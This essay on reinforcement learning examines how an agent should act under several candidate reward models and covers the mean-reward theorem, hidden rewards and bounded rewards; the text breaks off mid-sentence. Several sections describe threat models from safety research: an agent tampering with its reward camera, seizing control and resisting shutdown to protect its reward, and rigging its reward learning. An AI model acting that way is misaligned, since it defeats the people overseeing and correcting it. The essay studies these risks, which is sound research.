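# Optimising a weighted average of several reward models when the correct one cannot be tested

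## Two explanations of the same reward, and no test between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes actions, receives numbers called rewards, and learns to act so that it gets more reward. Whoever builds the agent chooses the rewards to stand for something, such as a won game or a satisfied customer. The agent has no direct access to that choice, so it has to work out what earns reward from its history of actions, observations and rewards.

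Often several explanations fit the rewards an agent has received. Usually that does little harm, either because the same behaviour is best under all of them or because the next few rewards show which ones were wrong. The choice is harder when different behaviour is best under each explanation from here on and the agent has no usable way to find out which is right. The standard advice from decision theory is to give each explanation a probability, work out how much reward a plan would collect under each, and pick the plan with the highest probability-weighted average. This advice depends on many unstated conditions. It matters why the agent can't find out which explanation is right, and it matters a lot whether rewards are on the same scale under each explanation.

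### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) presents the problem in its simplest form with a thought experiment. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explains it at length in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The thought experiment assumes a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. No such box exists, but assuming one that is always right rules out a badly chosen goal as the reason an agent goes astray.

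To get the number from the box to the agent, the designers point a camera at the box, run character-recognition software on the picture, and give the agent the result as its reward. One of the hosts asks why they don't simply tell the agent, in words, to make the world better. Cohen answers that the program has only actions and observations to work with. He has seen no convincing proposal for turning a sentence into a rule for choosing actions that match the sentence's meaning, though he doesn't call it impossible. Some physical process has to carry the goal into the machine, whether it is a camera or a feed of economic data over the internet.

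Now the agent goes back over its past rewards to work out what produced them. Two answers fit equally well:

- the *distal model*: reward equals the number that the box displays;
- the *proximal model*: reward equals the number in the camera's picture.

"Proximal" means close to the agent's own computation, and "distal" means far from it. Other answers are possible, such as the number sent down the wire after the software has run, but two are enough. If nothing has ever come between the box and the lens, the two numbers have always matched, so every past reward supports both models equally.

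Some vocabulary, since a good deal depends on it. A *world-model* is a hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards. A *candidate reward model*, or candidate for short, is a hypothesis about what determines the reward, so the distal and proximal models are two candidates. The agent's *credence* in candidate i, written w_i, is the probability it gives to that candidate, and all the credences sum to 1. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects, often with later rewards counting for less. The *value* of a policy on candidate i is then the return to expect if candidate i is correct:

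V_i(π) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ], with the agent following π and candidate i correct.

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a discounted sum of rewards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) instead adds up the rewards of a fixed-length episode, given the history so far. The example works with either sum. The best achievable value on candidate i is V_i*, and the *regret* of a policy π on that candidate is V_i* − V_i(π), the value the policy loses if candidate i is correct. The standard advice is to maximise the sum of w_i V_i(π) over all candidates.

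Suppose the box shows 0.4. The agent can either work on the world, which raises the box's number to 0.6, or leave the world alone and hang a card with a 1 written on it in front of the lens. Per step, work earns 0.6 on either model, while the card earns 0.4 on the distal model and 1 on the proximal model. Work therefore has a regret of 0 on the distal model and 0.4 on the proximal model, and the card has regrets of 0.2 and 0 respectively. The agent's history contains no cards, so it doesn't help the agent choose between the models.

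### Why an advanced agent would run the experiment

Cohen and his co-authors argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would experiment to find out which of the two explanations of its reward is correct. The full argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that it moves uncertainty about how the world will go into those assumptions. That makes the argument easy to dispute, because each assumption can fail separately.

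The argument assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen defends this assumption with the example of playing a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, a player has to guess early what earns points, test those guesses, and use the remaining plays to act on the one that held up. The assumption does not hold for narrow tasks, where a fixed routine can perform well without working out what the task is along the way.

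The next assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and considers the value of information. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards count, the agent shouldn't bother to test. It should test if the two are comparably likely, testing would lose it little reward, and it will be acting for a long time. Cohen has designed an agent for which this assumption fails, but he thinks ordinary progress in the field will produce agents that plan this way unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it.

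The argument depends most on the third assumption, that the two models are comparably plausible, or at least that the distal one isn't far more plausible at the outset. Whether that is true depends on the setting. For an agent that plays chess, "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis. The proximal model has to include planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a physical process, open to interference, that registers the win. Cohen finds the proximal model so much more complex that a rational agent would spend no time on it. But an agent that does economically useful work among people already needs a detailed picture of computers, cameras and infrastructure, so representing the proximal model adds almost no complexity.

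Cohen's argument about simplicity is informal. He compares how much each explanation has to contain, but neither he nor his hosts try to measure anything. One host asks whether designers could change the comparison by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as ones that don't count. Cohen replies that the marking needs a signal too, such as a button the designers press. The distal model stays the same, but the proximal model gains an exception, so that reward is what the camera records unless somebody has pressed the button. This makes the proximal model a bit more complicated. Enough changes like this might make it so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen says he would like to see people work on whether that's reasonable.

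The fourth assumption is that the agent can experiment without losing much reward. The obvious experiment here is to put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera and see which number the reward follows. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter add the condition that the agent should test "if that can be done without risking much reward". An agent with a short horizon does not meet this condition. Suppose the experiment loses the agent one full reward. That is a fifth of everything it could hope to collect if it cares only about the next five rewards, but a millionth if it cares about the next million. The chess player would also struggle to run an experiment, because it can only move pieces and would have to send some sort of message to the people watching through those moves.

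The less an agent loses by testing the two explanations, the less close in plausibility they need to be, so the argument applies more widely than "comparably plausible" suggests. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen wrote that even if the intended explanation is a good deal more plausible than the unintended one, a long-horizon agent with little to lose by testing would probably do so just in case. Chess is still an exception because the intended explanation there is so much more plausible.

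So the agent runs the test, and the reward equals the number the camera sees on the paper, which contradicts the distal model. From then on the agent works to maximise what the camera records. This becomes catastrophic under the last two assumptions, which are that some available course of action would let the agent take over the world, and that a much more capable player beats a less capable one whenever winning is possible. To guarantee maximal reward permanently, the agent would need to protect it from everything that could interfere, including people who want to switch the agent off.

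Those two can fail as well. Cohen's own suggestion is to seal the agent in an enclosure with the person who gives the rewards, and to have it care only about rewards that arrive before the door opens. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe an agent whose world-model eventually includes the fact that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward. Their result rests on a formal assumption, which they probe empirically. This setup removes the incentive to shape the outside world, but it doesn't help the agent decide which of two candidates to act on while it is still unsure.

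### Does a trained agent aim at reward at all?

All of this assumes an agent that tries to maximise reward, and some people think trained agents need not do this. The host of Hear This Idea raises the objection with Cohen, citing Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" and a follow-up by another writer. On this view, reward acts on the agent from outside as a filter, much as a breeder might pick the dog from a litter of ten that does best at some task, breed from it, and repeat. The resulting dogs are good at the task, but they haven't learned that there was a selection process and aren't seeking a treat. A policy could likewise do what its designers wanted without containing any hypothesis about the source of reward.

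Cohen has two replies. First, he suggests dropping the word "reward". An agent that moves between unfamiliar games must receive some observation, such as the score, that it treats as information about what it should be doing. Whatever that observation is called, it arrives through physical equipment and the agent can interfere with it. The same is true of a chatbot assistant guided by a user who occasionally tells it that an answer was perfect. Second, Cohen thinks it would take tremendous evidence to show that anything could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

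Cohen also regards part of the disagreement as verbal. When somebody says that a chess program "just wants to win", Cohen would say that the agent is convinced that reward comes from winning. He prefers his own wording because it makes clear that such an agent needs an enormous inductive bias (a built-in leaning towards one sort of hypothesis), and one can then ask whether a given system has it.

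Evolution looks like a counterexample, because it selected humans for passing on their genes and few of them pursue that as a goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on what has really happened, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world can test policies in situations that have never occurred. He concedes that a process which selects policies poorly, with big gaps between updates, might produce something that doesn't maximise reward in any meaningful sense.

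The point about observations is the better of the two replies, but it applies only to agents that must learn their goal while acting, which is narrower than Cohen wants. A system that finishes its training and then does one familiar job might need no such observation, and Cohen himself allows for such narrow systems. The blunter reply is weaker because it appeals to what seems incredible. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* calls some form of reward-seeking or fitness-seeking the most notable candidate among cheaply satisfied unintended motivations, but only a plausible one. The averaging problem remains either way, since it requires only that an agent, or a designer choosing on its behalf, has several candidate reward models and must pick a policy.

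### Taking the test away

Suppose the agent can't run the experiment. Using the same invented numbers, let p be its credence in the proximal model. Work averages 0.6, and the card averages 0.4(1 − p) + p, which is 0.4 + 0.6p. The agent is indifferent when p is one third, which means it finds the distal model twice as likely as the proximal one. If p is any higher, the agent puts the card over the lens.

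This example has a problem, though, because hanging the card is itself a test between the two models. An agent that hangs it will see the next reward and will then know which model was right. It could take the card down again if the distal model was right.

This holds generally when an agent sees every reward it earns. If two candidates give some policy different values, they must predict different rewards somewhere along that policy. An agent that follows the policy will then see rewards that are more likely under one candidate than the other. If rewards are noisy, a single try may provide very little evidence, but the agent can collect more by trying again. So when rewards are always visible, two candidates are untestable only if they agree on the value of every policy, and then it makes no difference which is correct. The problem matters only if something hides the reward, makes the test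 too expensive, or makes it come too late. People describe all three cases as ones that "cannot be tested".

Sometimes no policy can distinguish the candidate reward models, because the agent's observations would be equally likely under each one whatever it did and however long it tried. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a minimal example, in which two hypotheses assign different rewards to states that look exactly alike. No experiment can provide evidence about which hypothesis is correct, yet each has a different optimal action. The essay compares this to a person who cares about an invisible deity whose existence has no observable effects.

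The same essay notes that replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, averaged over the hypotheses, preserves every policy's expected return but not its expected regret. Suppose one hypothesis gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, the other gives the reverse, and each has credence one half. Any policy then has an expected reward of 0.5 per round, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1, so the expected regret is 0.5 per round. After the replacement, both directions give 0.5 for certain, so the expected regret is zero, even though the agent is no better informed.

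A monitored Markov decision process is a formal setting for hidden rewards, in which a separate mechanism (the monitor) controls whether the agent sees each reward. In an illustration by Kazemipour and colleagues, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never observe, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. Whatever value the unseen reward takes within its bounds, the environment looks the same to the agent. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem solvable, even though some rewards are hidden, if at least one policy is optimal for all the reward functions the agent can't tell apart, and unsolvable otherwise. A problem is "hopeless" if every policy is optimal for at least one of those reward functions, as when rewards are never visible.

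Whether the box and camera belong here depends on what counts as reward. If the reward is whatever number reaches the agent, the card refutes the distal model, as above. But if the agent treats that number as a report about its reward, it can keep the distal model after the experiment by holding that the box still sets the real reward and the card made the report false. The proximal model predicts the same reading, so nothing the agent observes will ever distinguish the two models. Cohen and colleagues describe the problem in similar terms in their abstract. Their idealised agent makes observations that inform it about its goal, but it can never separate the message from what the message refers to. It may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied people all along, and "no observation can refute that".

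Monitored decision processes settle this question by definition, in favour of the distal reading. Kazemipour and colleagues hold that the reward exists whether or not anyone displays it, so the task stays the same if a human supervisor goes home. They also assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or nothing, so a card with a false number on it can't occur. Their results are therefore informative about missing rewards but much less so about false ones.

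Cohen's button reintroduces the difficulty in a different way. While the designers hold it down, the agent sees no reward, so a proximal model can assign any number to those moments. One version assigns 0, another assigns 1, and both fit everything the agent will observe.

*A test exists but is not worth running.* In the environments of *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent collects coins whose rewards become visible only after it has pressed a button. An agent that assumes the best about unseen rewards goes to the small coin, because it is closer and looks as good as the large one, and never discovers its mistake. To learn which coin is better, it must first take a suboptimal detour to press the button. The detour is worthwhile with thousands of rounds left, but may well not be with only one. Whether it is worthwhile can be calculated from the horizon, the agent's credences and how much the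 answer would change its plan. "Cannot be tested" then means that the test is not worth running, which can stop being true if the test gets easier or the stakes go up.

*The agent chooses once, before any feedback.* Here evidence may be able to separate the candidates perfectly, but it arrives after the choice or goes to somebody else. This is common for trained systems. Kazemipour and colleagues list deployment among the ordinary reasons why an agent can't see its reward, and note that training may not have covered every state the agent will meet. Cohen and his host discuss a small example on Hear This Idea. During training, a game always places a star at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent earns reward for reaching it. Then the agent meets a level with the star on the left. "Reach the star" and "go right" fit the training rewards equally well. Cohen says that an agent that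 still saw its reward should try whichever explanation it finds more plausible and correct itself at once if it is wrong. He suspects that in some of the experiments on this problem, the agent no longer receives any reward by that stage, so it can't correct itself. It has to act on the credences it had at the end of training for as long as it runs.

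## Why an agent that will learn nothing more should maximise the average reward

An agent that will get no more evidence about its reward can stop tracking the candidate reward functions separately. It can average them, weighting each by the agent's credence in it, and plan as if the average were the true reward function. No other policy does better on the weighted-average objective than the one this planning produces. The proof takes five lines, and its conditions are the harder part.

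### The theorem and its proof

Write R_i(s) for the reward in state s if candidate i is correct. (The subscript now marks the candidate, not the time step.) The average reward function is

R̄(s) = Σ_i w_i R_i(s).

Suppose the candidates share the same dynamics, so that a policy π leads to any given sequence of states S₀, S₁, S₂, … with the same probability whichever candidate is correct. Suppose also that the agent will learn nothing more about which one that is. Then, for every policy π:

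1. Σ_i w_i V_i(π) = Σ_i w_i E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ R_i(S_t) ]
2. = E_π[ Σ_i w_i Σ_t γᵗ R_i(S_t) ]
3. = E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ Σ_i w_i R_i(S_t) ]
4. = E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ R̄(S_t) ]
5. = the value of π for the single reward function R̄.

Line 1 applies the definition of value, using the same expectation E_π for every candidate because they share the same dynamics. Line 2 uses the linearity of expectation. A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sum when the weights are constant, and the credences are constant here because no evidence will change them. Line 3 changes the order of addition, and line 4 substitutes the definition of R̄. The first and last expressions are equal for every policy, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

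In the example of the box and the camera, if the agent has a credence of one third in the proximal model, R̄ is two thirds of the box's number plus one third of the number in the picture. Work and the card both score 0.6 on R̄, the same tie as in the earlier calculation. The agent acts exactly as it would if its designers had wanted that mixture.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for a learner that watches an expert and infers what the expert is trying to achieve. Several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, so the learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. In the proof, the values of a policy from all starting states are (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy and R lists the reward of each state. Each row of the inverse matrix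 gives the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. These visit counts don't depend on the rewards, so computing a policy's values from the average rewards gives the same result as averaging its values under each reward function.

They claim a little more than this proof supports. They measure a policy's loss as the p-norm of its regrets from every starting state, and they state the theorem for all p. The argument works for p = 1, where the regrets are added, but it can fail for p = ∞, where only the largest regret counts. For example, suppose there are two equally likely candidates and two starting states. In the first state, the two actions have regrets of (1, 0) and (0, 1.1) on the two candidates. In the second, they have regrets of (0, 1) and (1.1, 0). Maximising the average reward selects (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the largest regret is 1 whichever candidate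 is correct. Choosing (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) instead makes the largest regret 1.1 on one candidate and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.55.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to continuous states in *Supervised Reward Inference*. The exchange of averages in line 2 then needs Fubini's theorem, which applies because they assume bounded returns. They train a network to predict rewards from examples of somebody's behaviour, using squared error as the loss. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the training converges on R̄. A designer who trains a reward model this way is therefore averaging over candidates, even if they didn't intend to. The theorem doesn't correct errors in the learned average, though. In their experiments, when the training data did not cover every region a policy might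 explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit.

Both papers define a policy as a rule from states to actions, so the policy cannot respond to the rewards it receives. Through this definition, their proofs assume that the agent has nothing more to learn.

### An action that is best on neither candidate

The average-optimal policy need not be optimal on any candidate. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two candidates and must choose one of three actions:

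| Action | Value on candidate 1 | Value on candidate 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

C has the highest average reward, even though an agent that knew which reward model was correct would never choose it. Its regret is 0.3 on both candidates, and it maximises the average as long as the credence in candidate 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. At a credence of 0.6 in candidate 1, an agent acting on its best guess would choose A, which averages 0.6, although C averages 0.7.

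If the agent could learn which candidate is correct before acting, without giving up any reward to do so, it would always get a return of 1. At equal credence, this would raise its expected return by 0.3, a gain called the *value of perfect information*.

### Probabilities and weights become interchangeable

The proof does not require the w_i to be probabilities. They could also be importance weights, chosen by someone who cares about all the goals and wants them traded off at those rates. Armstrong (2020), in *Probabilities, weights, sums*, makes this point about an agent told to maximise 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂. If the agent will learn nothing that helps it tell the reward functions apart, it should act the same way whether each 0.5 is a probability or an importance weight.

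Armstrong's equivalence also covers an even gamble between the candidates 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁. Each penalises what the other rewards, but their average is still 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂. The actions in the table above therefore still average 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, and the agent still chooses C. This gamble differs from the one between R₁ and R₂ only when the agent can learn more. An agent that learns which of the new candidates is correct can get 1.5, so perfect information is worth 0.8, compared with 0.3 in the original gamble. With pure importance weights, information is worth nothing because there is no fact to discover.

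A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that any actual person in this position would experiment anyway, by doing something that R₁ and R₂ reward differently and measuring the reward to work out which is correct. The commenter accepted the equivalence only for an agent that isn't permitted to update on its experience.

The objection is a good one when the agent sees its reward and acts more than once. C earns 0.7 whichever candidate is correct, so an agent that keeps choosing it never learns which one is. If the agent tries A first, it expects 0.5 in that round, but it then knows which candidate is correct and earns 1 in every later round. Over two rounds it expects a total of 1.5, compared with 1.4 from choosing C twice. Armstrong's claim still holds, because it explicitly assumes the agent will learn nothing more, but that assumption excludes many ordinary situations. It does fit a system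 that receives no reward after training, and hypotheses that no observation can distinguish.

### Why the average in the first place

The recommendation that an agent maximise the weighted average comes from expected-utility theory, not from this algebra. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The most disputed axiom is independence, which requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

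The weighted-average objective also treats return as utility, so a certain return of 0.7 is exactly as good as a 70% chance of 1. Suppose C returned 0.45 under both candidates instead of 0.7. Maximising the average would then favour A or B, which average 0.5. A cautious agent might still prefer the certain 0.45 to an even chance of getting nothing, and the theorem does not show that it should choose otherwise.

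John Harsanyi proved a parallel result for a group of people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) restates it for reinforcement learning. Suppose the preferences of each person and of the group satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's value function must then be a weighted sum of the members' value functions, with the same weights in every state and for every policy. A further condition keeps the weights positive.

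Replacing the people in Harsanyi's theorem with candidate reward models gives the weighted-average objective. The indifference condition is, if anything, easier to accept here, because if two policies have the same value whichever candidate is correct, it's hard to see a reason to prefer one. But the theorem doesn't determine the sizes of the weights. An agent's credences can serve as the weights only if all the rewards are on a common scale, which the theorem doesn't provide.

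The same paper compares Harsanyi's theorem with related results based on axioms that go back to the economist Gérard Debreu. Those results allow a monotonic function m of the values, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require m to be linear. If m is the square root, the certain 0.45 scores about 0.67 and the even chance of 1 scores 0.5, so the cautious choice scores higher. Anyone who rejects the average therefore has to reject one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or deny that return measures utility. The proof of the mean-reward theorem doesn't help settle either question.

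### Candidates that disagree about more than reward

The proof assumed that all the candidates share one discount factor. Suppose instead that one candidate discounts at 0.9 per step and another at 0.99, with equal credence in each. After fifty steps, a reward under the second candidate counts for more than a hundred times as much as the same reward under the first. The relative weights now depend on the time, so R̄ cannot be a fixed function of the state. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* reaches the same conclusion, that the combined reward has to depend on more than the current state.

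Disagreement about dynamics is a more serious problem, because it lets the agent learn from ordinary observations. If two candidates assign different probabilities to what happens next, the outcome is evidence for the one that gave it the higher probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each candidate by the probability that candidate gave to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The best policy must therefore depend on what the agent has seen.

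In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. Critch and Russell prove that a robot cannot follow it by maximising a weighted combination of their expected utilities if the weights stay fixed after it sees the cake. Harsanyi's fixed weights therefore fail when people hold different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that they are the special case in which everyone has the same beliefs.

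The same mathematics applies to a single uncertain agent. Critch and Russell show that a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two people (no other policy is better for one without being worse for the other) exactly when it is optimal for an agent that thinks a hidden, weighted coin decided which person's model of the world and utility function are correct. Here the agent starts with a credence of one half in each person's model. When it sees a red cake, its credence in Alice's model rises to 0.9, so giving her the whole cake is worth 27 and splitting it is worth 20. If its credence stayed at one half, it would value giving her the whole cake at only 15 and would split it. It is still correct to average V_i(π) over complete policies using the starting credences, but it is a mistake to apply those credences to later decisions after evidence has come in.

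The theorem holds even if the agent is very unsure how its world works and learns about it as it goes. That uncertainty only has to be independent of which reward candidate is correct, so that any given history has the same probability whichever candidate is correct.

### Keeping options open until the answer arrives

Suppose the agent can't investigate its reward, but somebody will eventually reveal the correct one. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this as a game between an assistant and a human. The human knows the true reward function and announces all of it at a random time, and until then the assistant learns nothing about it. The paper compares the assistant to a driver without a passenger, who goes somewhere convenient for many likely pickups, and to the staff of an empty restaurant, who prepare for a range of orders.

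After the announcement, the assistant should follow the optimal policy for the true reward. Turner and colleagues prove that its expected return, calculated before the announcement, has two parts. One is the return on R̄ that the assistant collects while it waits. The other measures how well it could do, on average over the candidates, from the state it is in when the announcement comes. They call a normalised version of the second part POWER.

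The balance is especially simple if the announcement has the same probability p at every step. The assistant should then act as if its reward were

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p Σ_i w_i V_i*(s),

where V_i*(s) is V_i* for an agent that starts in state s, and it should use a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. As p falls towards zero, the second term disappears and the assistant is back to maximising R̄.

Suppose the three actions from the table are doors that lock behind the agent. After entering one, the agent receives that door's number as its reward at every later step, while waiting outside earns no reward. Waiting is better than door C only if p is above about 26% with a discount factor of 0.9, or above about 2.4% with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent with a long horizon should therefore put off a permanent compromise even if the answer will probably take dozens of steps to arrive. *Combining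 Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) deals with agents that can also gather information about the reward, which adds a third consideration to the trade-off.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether this way of scoring policies matches the intuition that an agent should avoid side effects. In two gridworlds (small boards on which an agent moves from square to square), they compared an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal with one that was also penalised for changing its ability to pursue 20 randomly chosen reward functions. They revealed a new "true" reward after ten of the twenty steps and repeated this for 1,000 random reward functions. In the gridworld where a careless agent pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, the penalised agent scored higher 780 times. In the other, where a person walks back and forth in the way, it scored higher only 493 times, and they say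 they are unsure why the results differ. The experiments offer only mixed support for the penalty as a way to keep options open, though the theorem doesn't depend on them.

This model assumes that nothing the assistant does affects the time of the announcement. Turner and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when people and the agent share an environment, because the agent may then prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep optimising its present objective.

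### Steering the answer

An agent that can influence what it learns about its reward may prefer whichever answer is easiest to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the reply as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if medicine is. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

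A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function it arrives at depends only on facts about the environment, which the process merely reveals. Ordinary Bayesian credences are uninfluenceable in this sense, because an agent can choose to gather evidence but can't expect that evidence, on average, to raise its credence in a particular candidate. In a riggable process, the weights w_i depend on the policy, so they are not the constants that line 2 of the proof needs.

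The resulting behaviour can be worse on every candidate. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father would give only 1. But if banking is the right career, asking the mother gives 9 where asking the father would have given 10, and if medicine is right, it gives 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises the value of a process it can't rig never accepts such a certain loss, while every riggable process produces one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

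They also built the example as a gridworld, with money for the banker, a stethoscope for the doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per move. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". As long as it asks neither of them, the rules keep its reward function at an even average of the two careers. It therefore avoids asking and collects the money, for a nominal return of 4.9. Its return on the correct reward function is −0.1, when it could have had 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope. This agent does badly by maximising R̄ because the weights in its R̄ don't reflect what it knows about the parents' answers. The theorem justifies averaging only when the weights are the agent's real credences.

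Preventing the agent from shifting the average is not quite enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable, but after the reversal the agent earns its reward by losing. It has an incentive to reverse the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

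Their remedy is to define the correct reward by something the agent can't affect. If the agent is told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, a forged note gives it no information about the correct reward. In the gridworld, they define the correct reward as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, and an agent trained on this definition goes directly for the stethoscope in the case above. The drawback is that designers have to settle the definition in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable.

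## What bounded rewards prevent, and what they leave open

Even when an agent's weights are its real credences, a candidate that it barely believes can determine what it does. Suppose the agent must choose between two actions. Candidate A, with a credence of 0.99, assigns a reward of 1 to the first action and 0 to the second. Candidate B, with a credence of 0.01, assigns 0 to the first action and M to the second. The weighted average reward is then 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the first action and 0.01 × M for the second.

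If M is 1000, the second action has an average reward of 10 and the agent takes it, although it is 99% sure of getting nothing. This is called *swamping*, where one candidate determines the choice because its rewards are on a much larger scale. Candidate B determines the choice whenever M is above 99. If the credence in B were a thousand times smaller, M would have to be above 99,999. If M has no upper limit, swamping can happen at any credence above zero.

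Now suppose neither candidate can pay more than 1. The second action averages at most 0.01, so the agent takes the first. More generally, if every policy's value on candidate i lies between 0 and 1, then for any two policies π and π′

w_i V_i(π) − w_i V_i(π′) ≤ w_i.

A candidate reward model can therefore change the difference between two policies' weighted averages by at most its credence. With a credence of 0.01, it can overturn only a lead smaller than 0.01 in the weighted sum of the other candidates' rewards.

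### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether to accept a limit like this. In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, which is another way to stop enormous prizes from dominating a decision. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain the difficulty with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability below 10^−21, and the person dies that night.

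Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*: for any sure gain and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is big enough that the tiny chance of it beats the sure gain.
- It is *timid*: in some cases, no increase in the size of a prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It is not transitive: a first gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

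An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper bound and timid if it has one. Bounding rewards therefore makes the agent timid.

Timidity leads to strange choices. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life already bring a person very close to the upper bound. One coin toss gives those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With bounded value the first gamble can be better, because the extra years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away. A bound on total value also makes local decisions depend on distant events. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the total is near its limit and relieving extreme poverty on Earth adds almost nothing.

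Recklessness has its own drawbacks. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so it is better than any prize it can give. Someone who had just won a prize, however large, would always trade it for another ticket. Reckless agents also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite certainty. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that is nearly sure infinite payoffs are impossible. If reckless, it would probably devote almost all its resources to looking for one, even though it could have built a utopia.

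Bernoulli's proposal works badly near its probability threshold. Even after Beckstead and Thomas repair its most obvious faults, it treats a chance of creating 10^80 lives as no better than a chance of creating one, if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. The proposal also wouldn't help with the opening example, because a credence of 0.01 is too large for anyone to ignore.

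The most important result for averaging, which follows from Harsanyi's theorem, is that the weighted sum is unbounded if any candidate with a positive weight is unbounded (setting aside cases where candidates cancel each other out). A bound therefore has to cover every candidate to work. An agent with 99.9% credence in bounded candidates and 0.1% in an unbounded one is still reckless.

The case against timidity matters more or less here depending on where the bound comes from. In the example with the box and the camera, neither model can give a reward above 1 per step. The designers built that limit into the signal, so an agent can take it into account without making a questionable claim about value. A designer who is unsure what is worth pursuing and caps every candidate at 1 to be safe does make such a claim, and the coin toss and distant galaxies examples count against it.

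### The width of the bounds acts as a weight

Bounding all the candidates doesn't determine which one controls the choice of action. If candidate A in the opening example is capped at 1 and candidate B at 100, the second action can average 1, which is higher than 0.99.

The algebra is short. Replace each V_i by a_i V_i + b_i, with a_i positive. The objective becomes

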